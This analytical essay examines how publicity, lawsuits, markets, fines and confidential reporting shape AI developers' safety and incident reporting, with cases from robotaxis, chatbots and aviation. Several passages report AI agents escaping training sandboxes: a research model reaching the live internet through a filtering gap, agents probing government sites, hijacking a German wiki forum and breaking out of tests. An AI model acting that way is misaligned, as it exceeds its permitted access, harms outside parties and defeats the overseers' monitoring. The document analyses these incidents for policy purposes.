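In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day, Uber suspended its tests in every city, a week before Arizona's governor barred it from testing there. The company resumed testing nine months later in Pittsburgh, at lower speeds and with two employees in each car.

Uber suspended its tests because of a single fatal crash, not a rising count. Federal investigators found that its test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months, mostly because other vehicles had hit them, and the tests had continued. Uber would have had good reason to stop after the death even if no newspaper had covered it, so its suspension is weak evidence about publicity. Toyota's reaction is more informative because it also paused some of its public road tests, although nothing had gone wrong with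 its own cars. It said the fatal crash might have upset its test drivers.

Other companies could also learn from the crash. Richards and colleagues cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk from the official investigation reports, but they note that most AI incidents have no such reports.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, withdrew under more direct pressure. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

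In California, the regulator's order caused the withdrawal. Elsewhere, Cruise chose to withdraw, and the lost permit, the injury and the accusation of dishonesty could all have contributed. Earlier incidents may have mattered too. In August, the regulator had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the October crash, so part of its trouble came from how it reported the incident.

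Both companies responded at first by driving less. Cruise's reported collisions fell to almost none because its cars were hardly driving, so the drop is not evidence either way on whether the cars had become safer per mile.

A count of crashes did lead to action against Tesla, because a regulator with legal powers was looking for a pattern. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in August 2021 after it identified 11 crashes at emergency scenes involving Teslas with driver assistance switched on. More than two years later, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened another investigation four months after the recall because crashes had continued.

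### Chatbots after the suicide lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new safety features the same week. After two more families sued in December, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

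The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. OpenAI published an account of its safeguards and plans that day and launched parental controls about a month later.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits at least sped up these changes. But companies often work on such features for months, and American regulators and California's legislature were also pressing chatbot companies that autumn, so we can't tell from the dates how much of the response was due to the lawsuits.

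Some of the improvement in ChatGPT came too early for the Raine lawsuit to have caused it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, nearly three weeks before the family sued. By Mengesha and colleagues' figures, the share of bad responses to conversations about self-harm fell in 2025, and about three-quarters of that fall came in August, with a model OpenAI had trained before the lawsuit. Garcia's case against a competitor could still have influenced that model.

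Individual deaths and the prospect of paying damages seem to have mattered far more than any count. The AIID held only a few individual cases, and OpenAI published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning only in late October 2025, after launching the parental controls.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better documented, and the order of events is important.

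| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 20 | It links the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The public learns of the attack |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| September 20 | A research model reaches the live internet |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses this incident and a wider pause |
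| October 1 | The wider pause ends |

The July dates come from *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They show that OpenAI stopped the tests two days before the public knew of the attack. News coverage therefore cannot have caused that decision, although the company may have expected coverage if it continued the tests.

The August measures came after four weeks of publicity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), continued smaller ones, and announced new rules for keeping control of models during training. Public pressure could have influenced these measures, but so could the findings of OpenAI's own investigation.

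In September, a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's explanation quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

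The report that disclosed the incident also announced the wider pause, so OpenAI had decided to pause before the public could react. That single incident most likely triggered the decision. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the company's second in three months. But after the publicity over the summer, OpenAI may have been more willing to pause for an incident it would once have handled quietly.

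Staff may also have influenced OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a staff meeting in early September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rival developers. The discussion followed resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents breaking out of tests, but this order of events doesn't show that they caused it. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time, which may have made it easier to pause training.

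Changes that outlast a pause matter more for safety than the pause. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that training had restarted. By November, OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet. These are changes to how the company works, but outsiders can't tell whether publicity caused them without a comparable developer that had the same failures in private.

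Publicity also appears to have affected what OpenAI discloses. The company kept quiet for weeks about an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. When it disclosed the incident, it said that AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it would expand its own approach.

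### Do users leave?

There is little sign that the Hugging Face attack drove users away from OpenAI. Seven weeks after the attack became public, Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for its new model was straining its computers. Demand might have been higher still without the attack.

Opinion polls also suggest that people can worry about AI and keep using it. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% over the same period. Recorded incidents rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, with no matching rise in concern.

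These polls did not test the effect of incident news. Some people may have become more worried after reading about a death, while others became less worried after using a chatbot at work. A better test would show randomly chosen people a real incident report and then track how much they used the product involved. A 2023 study by Feffer and colleagues, cited by Richards and colleagues, used the AIID in a university machine learning course and found that students came to feel more urgency about AI harms. However, students' attitudes are weak evidence of whether customers would cancel their subscriptions.

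On this evidence, customers have so far put less pressure on developers than regulators and courts have.

### Share prices and insurance

Investors could punish a company within hours of an incident. Researchers usually measure their reaction with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the rest of the market would have predicted:

**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

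If a share falls 5% on a day when a fall of 1% would be expected from the market's movement, the abnormal return is −4%. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over a short period around the news.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Inaccurate systems cost companies the most, followed by unsafe systems, privacy violations and unfair treatment, so a company that cared only about its share price would have more reason to prevent inaccuracy than unfair treatment.

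*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. It also found a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. The study covered only five American firms, so one or two that were in trouble for other reasons could account for most of the 21.04% average. Corporate scandals typically cost companies 1% to 2% of their value, according to research reviewed by Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*.

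Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 European data-protection fines of at least €450,000 and concluded that some repeat offenders and their shareholders treat fines as a cost of doing business. Meta and its subsidiaries received four of the fines, worth €912 million in total. The researchers describe the offences as violations of AI ethics, but one was an ordinary data breach at British Airways, so the study is better evidence about data-protection fines than about AI incidents.

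Investors may also react to the risk of incidents before any occur. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well each company managed social risks. Over about two weeks, the lowest-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

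Their model explains why the penalty might fall mainly on the worst companies. It assumes that

**chance of a serious incident = baseline + η × AI use × (1 − quality of risk management)²**

where η measures how strongly AI use adds to the risk, and the quality of risk management runs from 0 to 1. Raising quality from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the added risk, because (1 − 0.5)² is 0.25. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only the last quarter. The share prices fit this pattern. The bottom fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but there was little difference among the better companies. Investors would then give a negligent company a reason to become average, but an average company little reason to become excellent.

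The release of ChatGPT was not an incident, though, and it changed expectations about many things at once. Also, among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought those with low ratings and bet against those with high ratings returned about 55% over the two years after the release. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for bearing risk, but a chief executive could just as easily conclude that investors no longer penalised poor risk management.

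Event studies are harder to interpret when a few companies dominate an industry. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that bad news about a chipmaker such as Intel can raise the share price of its rival AMD, and therefore any industry index that includes AMD. Suppose an AI developer's shares fall 5% after an incident. The incident appears to have caused a 6% loss if the industry index rises 1% because investors expect rivals to gain customers, but only a 2% loss if the index falls 3% because they expect stricter rules for everyone.

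These studies also provide little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology firms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded during the years studied.

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. A company without cover has to pay for its own incidents, which gives it more reason to prevent them. But insurers can withdraw cover because they cannot estimate a risk, even if no particular incident prompted them. There is also no clear case of a developer changing a model to satisfy an insurer.

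### Mines, workplaces and heart surgery

The best evidence on mines comes from *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017). It studies a 2010 American law that required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government had already published those records online, so the law changed only where people would see them. The paper compares mines whose owners were subject to the law with mines whose owners were not.

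After the law took effect, safety citations at the affected mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per hour of work fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines gave up some production for safety. Mines report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations. The similar fall in both makes it less likely that the mines merely reported fewer injuries.

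Chincholikar and Chawla found that AI companies' financial filings hardly ever mention specific incidents. The mining result suggests that reporting incidents from a specialist database in those filings could change the companies' conduct, even if it revealed no new incidents.

From 2009, the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, issued press releases about workplaces whose violations brought fines above a cut-off, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened near workplaces fined just above the cut-off with what happened near those fined just below it. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local press.

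After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson suggests that employers feared how their own workers would react. The publicity changed the behaviour of companies that had not been in the news, much as Uber's crash led Toyota to pause its tests.

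Publicity can also improve the figures while making people worse off. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. Their patients' hospital care in the year before surgery had cost roughly 4% to 5% less than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest.

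In an invented example, a surgeon operates on 100 low-risk patients, one of whom dies, and 100 high-risk patients, five of whom die. The published death rate is 3%. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 1%. But if ten of them then die without surgery, total deaths rise from six to eleven.

The two states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed. AI developers also choose whom to serve. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, it removed many of the users most likely to come to harm while using it. Whether teenagers as a whole became safer depends on what they did instead. Some may have talked to a parent, and others may have moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

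### A market with a few large developers

The 73% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a press release about an AI developer. A local story about a factory may tell its neighbours something they would not otherwise have heard. Journalists already cover OpenAI closely, so an official announcement of a major incident would add little new information. Announcements could add more about minor incidents that the press doesn't report, or about small developers that get little coverage.

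Publicity could spread through the AI industry faster than it did among workplaces, because a handful of developers watch one another closely and hire from the same group of researchers. But customers have few alternatives, and may stay with a developer they distrust if they think its rivals are no better. Song and colleagues found that large companies lose proportionately less after a failure, which suggests that falling share prices will put the least pressure on the biggest developers.

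The effect of publicity is also hard to measure because there are few AI developers. New York's reporting law has a revenue cut-off that resembles OSHA's cut-off for fines. Johnson could compare many workplaces on either side of OSHA's cut-off, but hardly any AI developers will be close to New York's.

A regulator could get around this by comparing incidents instead of companies. For example, if it held confidential reports of 60 minor faults, it could publish 30 at random and hold back the rest for six months. If developers fixed 24 of the published faults within three months but only 15 of the others, publicity would have raised the share fixed by an estimated 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 53. The regulator would have to confirm the repairs itself and exclude any fault that users urgently need to know about. If developers expected every report to be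 published eventually, they might hurry to fix all the faults, which would make publicity look less effective than it was.

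## What happens when developers influence both safety and reporting?

A developer can lower its incident count by preventing incidents or by keeping them out of the record. The public sees only the count, so it may reward both equally. Other industries have spent decades trying to make honest reporting worthwhile, with mixed results.

### A count that feeds back on itself

The following model is original and illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data. It assumes that each year's reports put pressure on developers, who then have fewer incidents the next year:

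**next year's incidents = H × exp(−s × this year's incidents)**

*H* is the number of incidents that would occur each year without public pressure. The strength of the response, *s*, is trust (*t*) times the detection rate (*p*) times *g*, developers' sensitivity to each report the public believes. The formula has the same form as the simplified alarm function for epidemics, with developers' precautions in place of the public's. The evidence that reported counts change developers' behavior is weak, so the model shows only what would follow if they did.

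Suppose H is 1,000, t is 0.5, p is 20% and g is 0.01, so s is 0.001. If there are 1,000 incidents in the first year, there will be 368 in the second, 692 in the third and 500 in the fourth. The swings shrink until incidents settle at about 567 a year, of which the public sees 113. The table shows where incidents settle if trust or detection changes.

| Change | s | True incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
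| None | 0.001 | 567 | 113 |
| Detection halves to 10% | 0.0005 | 703 | 70 |
| Trust halves to 0.25 | 0.0005 | 703 | 141 |
| Detection doubles to 40% | 0.002 | 426 | 171 |

Halving detection and halving trust reduce safety equally, but halving detection lowers the number of reported incidents, while halving trust raises it. Doubling detection prevents a quarter of incidents but raises the reported count by half. A regulator choosing among these changes to get the lowest reported count would halve detection, which would cause 136 more incidents a year.

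The loop does not always settle. Let h* be the level at which this year's and next year's incidents are equal, so that h* = H × exp(−s × h*). If incidents are slightly above h* this year, they will be below it next year by about s × h* times as much. Deviations therefore shrink when s × h* is less than 1 and grow when it is more. At the boundary, s × h* is exactly 1, so h* is H × exp(−1), and

**s × H = e ≈ 2.718**

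Below that value incidents settle, and above it they keep swinging between high and low. The swings happen because developers improve safety after a bad year, then put less effort into it after a good year, when the public is less worried. In the starting example s × H is 1, but if detection rose to 100%, it would be 5. Incidents would then go from 567 to 59, 746, 24 and 887, and eventually alternate between about 8 and 960. With these numbers, the swings become permanent once detection passes about 54%.

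Real developers are unlikely to swing so much, because they cannot overhaul their safety work in a year and many fixes last. If they moved only halfway each year towards the level the formula gives, s × H could reach 3 × e³, or about 60, before the loop became unstable. Incidents would then settle at about 265 a year even with full detection. Lasting swings are more plausible when developers respond with measures they can easily reverse, such as extra human reviewers or a temporary limit on what a product can do.

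### Safety or concealment

So far, we have assumed that developers respond to pressure only by becoming safer. Suppose a developer with 1,000 incidents a year and a detection rate of 20% wants to reduce its reports from 200 to 150. It could either reduce incidents to 750 or lower the detection rate to 15%.

| Choice | True incidents | Detection rate | Reports | Unreported incidents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
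| Prevent a quarter of incidents | 750 | 20% | 150 | 600 | 50 |
| Conceal more of them | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 850 | 10 |

Both choices produce the same headlines, so public pressure gives the developer no reason to prefer safety, which costs 40 more. Only a penalty for unreported incidents can make up the difference. If *F* is the expected penalty for each one, safety is cheaper when

**50 + 600 × F < 10 + 850 × F**

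which means that F must exceed 40 ÷ 250, or 0.16. If the costs are in millions of dollars, that is $160,000 per unreported incident. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities ever find out. If they eventually discover 2% of unreported incidents, the fine has to be more than $8 million for each.

That calculation assumes the developer is penalized for every unreported incident, including those it never knew about. If the law instead punishes only deliberate silence, and the developer knowingly hides the 50 incidents that separate 200 reports from 150, the expected penalty for each hidden incident has to exceed 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, which is five times as much. Concealment can also be legal. A developer can close its complaints channel or stop reading its logs, so that it learns of fewer incidents it would have to report.

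### The penalty for looking

Suppose two developers each have 1,000 incidents from the same amount of use. One searches thoroughly and reports 400, and the other barely looks and reports 100. To the public, the thorough developer appears four times as dangerous.

Companies have faced this problem with pollution. In the 1990s, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for a costly review of its operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the result, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state would never have known about the violations without the company's own review.

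Pfaff and Sanchirico explain why ordinary fines cannot solve the problem. In their model, a firm has to investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of any fault the firm leaves unfixed. Suppose a fault does 100 of harm. Finding it costs 20 and fixing it costs another 40, so society gains 40 if the firm does both. The regulator catches an unfixed fault 50% of the time if the firm has investigated and 20% if it has not.

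| What the firm does | Expected cost with a fine of 200 | Expected cost if the fine is 500 for firms that did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates and fixes the fault | 60 | 60 |
| Investigates and leaves it | 120 | 120 |
| Does not investigate | 40 | 100 |

A fine of 200 gives a firm that knows about the fault the right incentive to fix it, because the firm would otherwise expect to pay 100, which equals the harm. But the firm does even better if it never finds out about the fault. Fining every firm 500 would remove the advantage of ignorance, but firms that investigate would then be willing to spend up to 250 to prevent 100 of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging the higher fine only to firms that did not investigate.

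Raising the fine for companies that do not audit themselves encourages auditing without exempting anyone from penalties. This also answers an objection to offering immunity to companies that do audit themselves, which is that they would then have less reason to prevent violations.

The regulator needs to know who investigated, but often cannot find out. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on what the regulator can observe, such as how it detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm took corrective action. For example, the fine would be lower if the evidence came from the firm's own audit. An AI developer's search effort may be easier to verify than a factory's, because reviewing logs leaves a record of which logs someone reviewed and when.

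### Leniency for developers that report themselves

Fines for silence work better alongside a reason to speak up. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, anyone who has done something harmful can report it and pay a reduced fine, or stay quiet and risk the full one. A person who cares only about the average cost will report if

**reduced fine ≤ chance of being caught × full fine**

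If the full fine is $10 million and the authorities catch 20% of offenders, a developer that doesn't report a violation expects to pay $2 million. Reducing the fine for those that do report to $2 million, or slightly less, is enough to make it report. It still expects to pay $2 million for each violation, so it has as much reason to avoid violations as before. The authorities save money because they no longer have to investigate developers that report, and developers avoid the risk of a ruinous fine.

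In this model, the common objection that leniency weakens deterrence holds only if the discount is too generous. Under full immunity, the developer's expected cost would fall from $2 million to nothing. A discount can also be too small to persuade anyone to report. If the chance of being caught is 4% and the fine is halved, a developer would have to pay $5 million to avoid an expected $400,000. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small.

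Finding one discount that suits every incident is also hard. A robotaxi company can expect someone to notice a crash, but a developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own network may face only a 2% chance of discovery, or an expected fine of $200,000, so it would not volunteer to pay a reduced fine of $2 million. If the regulator cut the reduced fine to $200,000 for everyone, it would hear about the internal incident, but developers would pay far too little for visible ones. Kaplow and Shavell recommend larger reductions for people who confess when the authorities have little evidence. A developer that reports an incident nobody else knows about should therefore pay much less than one that reports after a journalist has called.

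Their calculation covers only the fine. If a report also costs the developer $3 million in lost customers and lawsuits, even full immunity from fines will not make reporting worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that people know what they have done, so the regulator still has to get developers to look for incidents.

### What American polluters chose to confess

Under a policy finalised in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that found a violation through systematic auditing, promptly disclosed and fixed it, and cooperated. The agency could still make them pay back whatever they had gained by breaking the rules, which limits how much the waiver weakens deterrence. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA called the policy a success.

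Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, looked at what those organisations had disclosed.

| Type of violation | Disclosed under the policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

Of the 600 disclosed violations in one EPA newsletter, 511 apparently came from a single telephone company that had not told local authorities about batteries containing acid. The disclosed violations also carried smaller fines before any discount, which suggests that they were less serious. This is partly because the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. Even so, a similar offer to AI developers could bring in hundreds of reports about paperwork and few about dangerous behaviour. Adding these to the incident count would cause a surge that had little to do with safety.

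Companies that agree to police themselves may become safer. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that joined the EPA's self-policing scheme went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. There was good evidence of this improvement only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of violations. Regulators also inspected facilities with clean records less often after they joined, but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others. The facilities chose to take part, so some may have been improving anyway. The result is a reason to be lenient with AI developers that have good records and to keep inspecting the rest.

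Inspections are still necessary, because a fine motivates people to confess only if they expect to be caught. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) concludes that self-policing reduces the cost of inspections but cannot eliminate it, because the threat of being caught must remain credible.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Some aviation regulators go further than discounts by promising not to punish people who report their own mistakes and by keeping their names secret. In a collection of proposals for reporting AI incidents, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote an argument by Brundage and colleagues that whoever shares an incident gets the bad publicity, while everyone else benefits. This argument applies to both aviation and AI.

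Danish aviation shows how disclosure and legal protection can change the number of incidents reported. In 1997, a freedom of information law made the Danish aviation authority disclose the contents of its incident reports. *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007), says that by 1998 the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996. In 2001, parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75%, and that the authority learned of many air traffic control problems that nobody had reported before. It received 3,617 reports in 2002. Anyone using these counts to measure danger would have concluded that Danish flying became much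 safer in 1998 and much more dangerous after 2001.

Denmark's immunity for people who report does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and reports are due within 72 hours, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference work. People can be fined for failing to report or for revealing what someone reported. If a pilot reports an air traffic controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too. Staying silent is therefore risky whenever someone else saw what happened. An AI regulator could create a similar risk by taking reports from cloud providers and business customers as well as developers.

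Because Denmark introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together, its figures cannot show how much each contributed. Other cases suggest that fear of punishment strongly discourages reporting. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. In the United States, controllers supplied about 1% of the reports in a NASA safety database until they got their own confidential, non-punitive programme. Their share then rose to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, add that confidential reports are usually more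 candid.

More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying. After a Danish campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not, reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. Total reports across Danish aviation averaged about 3,700 a year over roughly the same period, so a general loss of interest in reporting probably does not explain the fall. The fall is encouraging, but it concerns one problem, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout.

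The American experience is less encouraging. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) examined a scheme that lets airline staff report their own violations without fear of punishment. The audit began after a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for the scheme to cover the accident. The review committee, which included a government inspector who had previously flown for the same airline, agreed, and the pilots received letters of warning.

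The auditors argued that the scheme should exclude accidents, because investigators would learn of them anyway and granting immunity would produce no new information. They also found that some committees treated the scheme as an amnesty, while many pilots considered even extra training a punishment, and that pilots at three airlines had withdrawn. Airlines reported the same problems and proposed the same fixes quarter after quarter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received too little detail to identify national trends.

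These schemes mostly protect employees. A pilot could die from a mistake and gains little from hiding it after landing, whereas a company may profit from the practice that caused an incident. A closer comparison for AI developers is an FAA programme that lets airlines disclose their own violations without a civil penalty. According to passages quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch, the inspector general's 2014 audit, *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, found that the FAA did not make sure that airlines carried out their promised fixes, or check whether the fixes worked. In 2015 the FAA moved further from penalties towards cooperation. *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FAA had not assessed whether the new policy was making flying safer.

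Proposals for AI address some of these weaknesses. GovAI wants regulators to require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and then to check that they have fixed them. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from their reports, and having them pay a deposit that they get back in stages as long as they report in good faith. A deposit helps with incidents that regulators are unlikely to discover, because the developer has money at stake even if it does not expect a fine. But someone still has to judge whether the developer has reported in good faith.

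Stein-Perlman and colleagues also list a proposal for a trusted third party, rather than the regulator, to hold reports of near misses. NASA does this for American aviation. The FAA pays for most of the database, but NASA runs it, removes identifying details, makes it public and passes any accidents on to investigators. A similar system for AI would show the public what goes wrong across the industry but not which developer was responsible. This would protect candid developers, but customers could not identify and leave careless ones, so public pressure would have to work through the regulator.

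### When people misreport on purpose

Epidemiologists also collect data from people who have reasons to lie. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* cites a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, but observers found that nearly 90% wore them improperly or not at all. An authority that believed the survey would have expected far fewer infections than occurred.

The paper models this as a signalling game, in which one side has private information and chooses what to reveal, and the other decides how much to believe. People know whether they are vaccinated and wear masks. Some gain by lying, for instance by keeping access to their workplace, but widespread lying worsens the epidemic and reduces what everyone gains. The health authority compares people's reports with hospital admissions, which are much harder to fake. It judges each possible explanation of a report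 roughly as follows:

**credibility = prior belief × chance of this report if the explanation is true × exp(−λ × mismatch with hospital data)**

λ determines how much the hospital data count. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The same method could help an AI regulator judge a developer that reports very few incidents. Suppose the regulator thinks the developer is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding incidents. Either kind of developer would report few incidents, so the low count doesn't change those odds. But suppose insurance claims fit badly with the developer being safe (a mismatch of 2) and perfectly with concealment (a mismatch of 0). If λ is 1, the regulator multiplies the weight on "safe" by exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the probability that the developer is safe drops from 50% to about 12%.

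The researchers simulated 26 weeks of an epidemic among 10,000 people with different amounts of lying. The table shows when the reproduction number fell below 1.

| Who lies | Few precautions at the start | More precautions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who responds | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some people who break the rules | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| Everyone who breaks the rules | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

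Lying delayed control but did not always prevent it. When everyone who broke the rules lied, the reports became useless and the authority had to rely on hospital data and its prior beliefs. Raising the share of people who did not respond also weakened control in all three situations, most of all when those who did respond were honest.

Weighting reports by credibility works only against some kinds of dishonesty. The researchers also tested their method on real American vaccination and hospital data to which they had added artificial distortions. When the riskiest people were the most likely to misreport, the method reduced errors in estimated vaccination by about 72% compared with the best alternative. It did no better than simpler methods against random errors, and methods that used the raw reports did better when the bias changed over time. Developers' reporting habits are likely to change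 with laws and public attitudes, so a regulator should not expect credibility weights to replace regular measurement.

*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows why misreporting has lasting effects. An authority that overestimates how many people are taking precautions responds too weakly, and the epidemic stays out of control for longer. In the paper's framework, what the authority observes depends on both the true state of the epidemic and the authority's previous policy. The same applies to AI incidents. If a regulator introduces a fine for not reporting incidents this year, next year's reports will reflect the fine as well as any change in safety.

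### Audits and published search effort

An independent audit of a random sample of logs can estimate each developer's detection rate. If the public then divided reported counts by that rate, developers would have much less reason to conceal incidents. The developer that prevented a quarter of its incidents would have an estimated 150 ÷ 20%, or 750. The one that concealed more of them would have an estimated 150 ÷ 15%, or 1,000, so the 10 it spent would not have lowered its estimate. Developers would also no longer be penalized for looking harder for incidents, because 400 reports at 40% detection and 100 reports at 10% both imply 1,000 incidents.

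A regulator could base fines on the same estimate. A small sample is so unlikely to uncover any particular hidden incident that the fine for each one found would have to be enormous to deter developers. Charging a modest amount for every incident estimated from the sample would give the developer the same incentive on average, though courts might resist punishing a company for incidents that nobody has individually identified.

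Publishing corrected figures could also cause an overreaction. In the feedback model, the public responds to 20% of incidents. If it reacted as strongly to each estimated incident as to each reported one, s would rise fivefold and incidents would begin to swing between 8 and 960. People would probably adjust once they understood that the new figures were estimates, but a regulator would be wise to recalculate earlier years the same way, so that nobody mistakes a change of method for a rise in incidents.

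Until audits exist, developers could at least publish how much they searched for incidents. Suppose one developer reviews 4 million randomly chosen conversations and finds 400 incidents, while another reviews 500,000 and finds 100. The first reports four times as many incidents, but its rate is one per 10,000 conversations, half that of the second. Anthropic has already published the number of transcripts it searched for break-ins. Ryan and colleagues advise reading COVID-19 case numbers alongside testing rates for the same reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether customers or journalists would pay attention to search effort for AI.

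A developer could also game this figure by reviewing millions of harmless conversations, such as requests for recipes, to appear both diligent and safe. Even a large, honest search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. An outside auditor would therefore have to choose which conversations to review and plant some known incidents among them to measure how many the reviewers catch.

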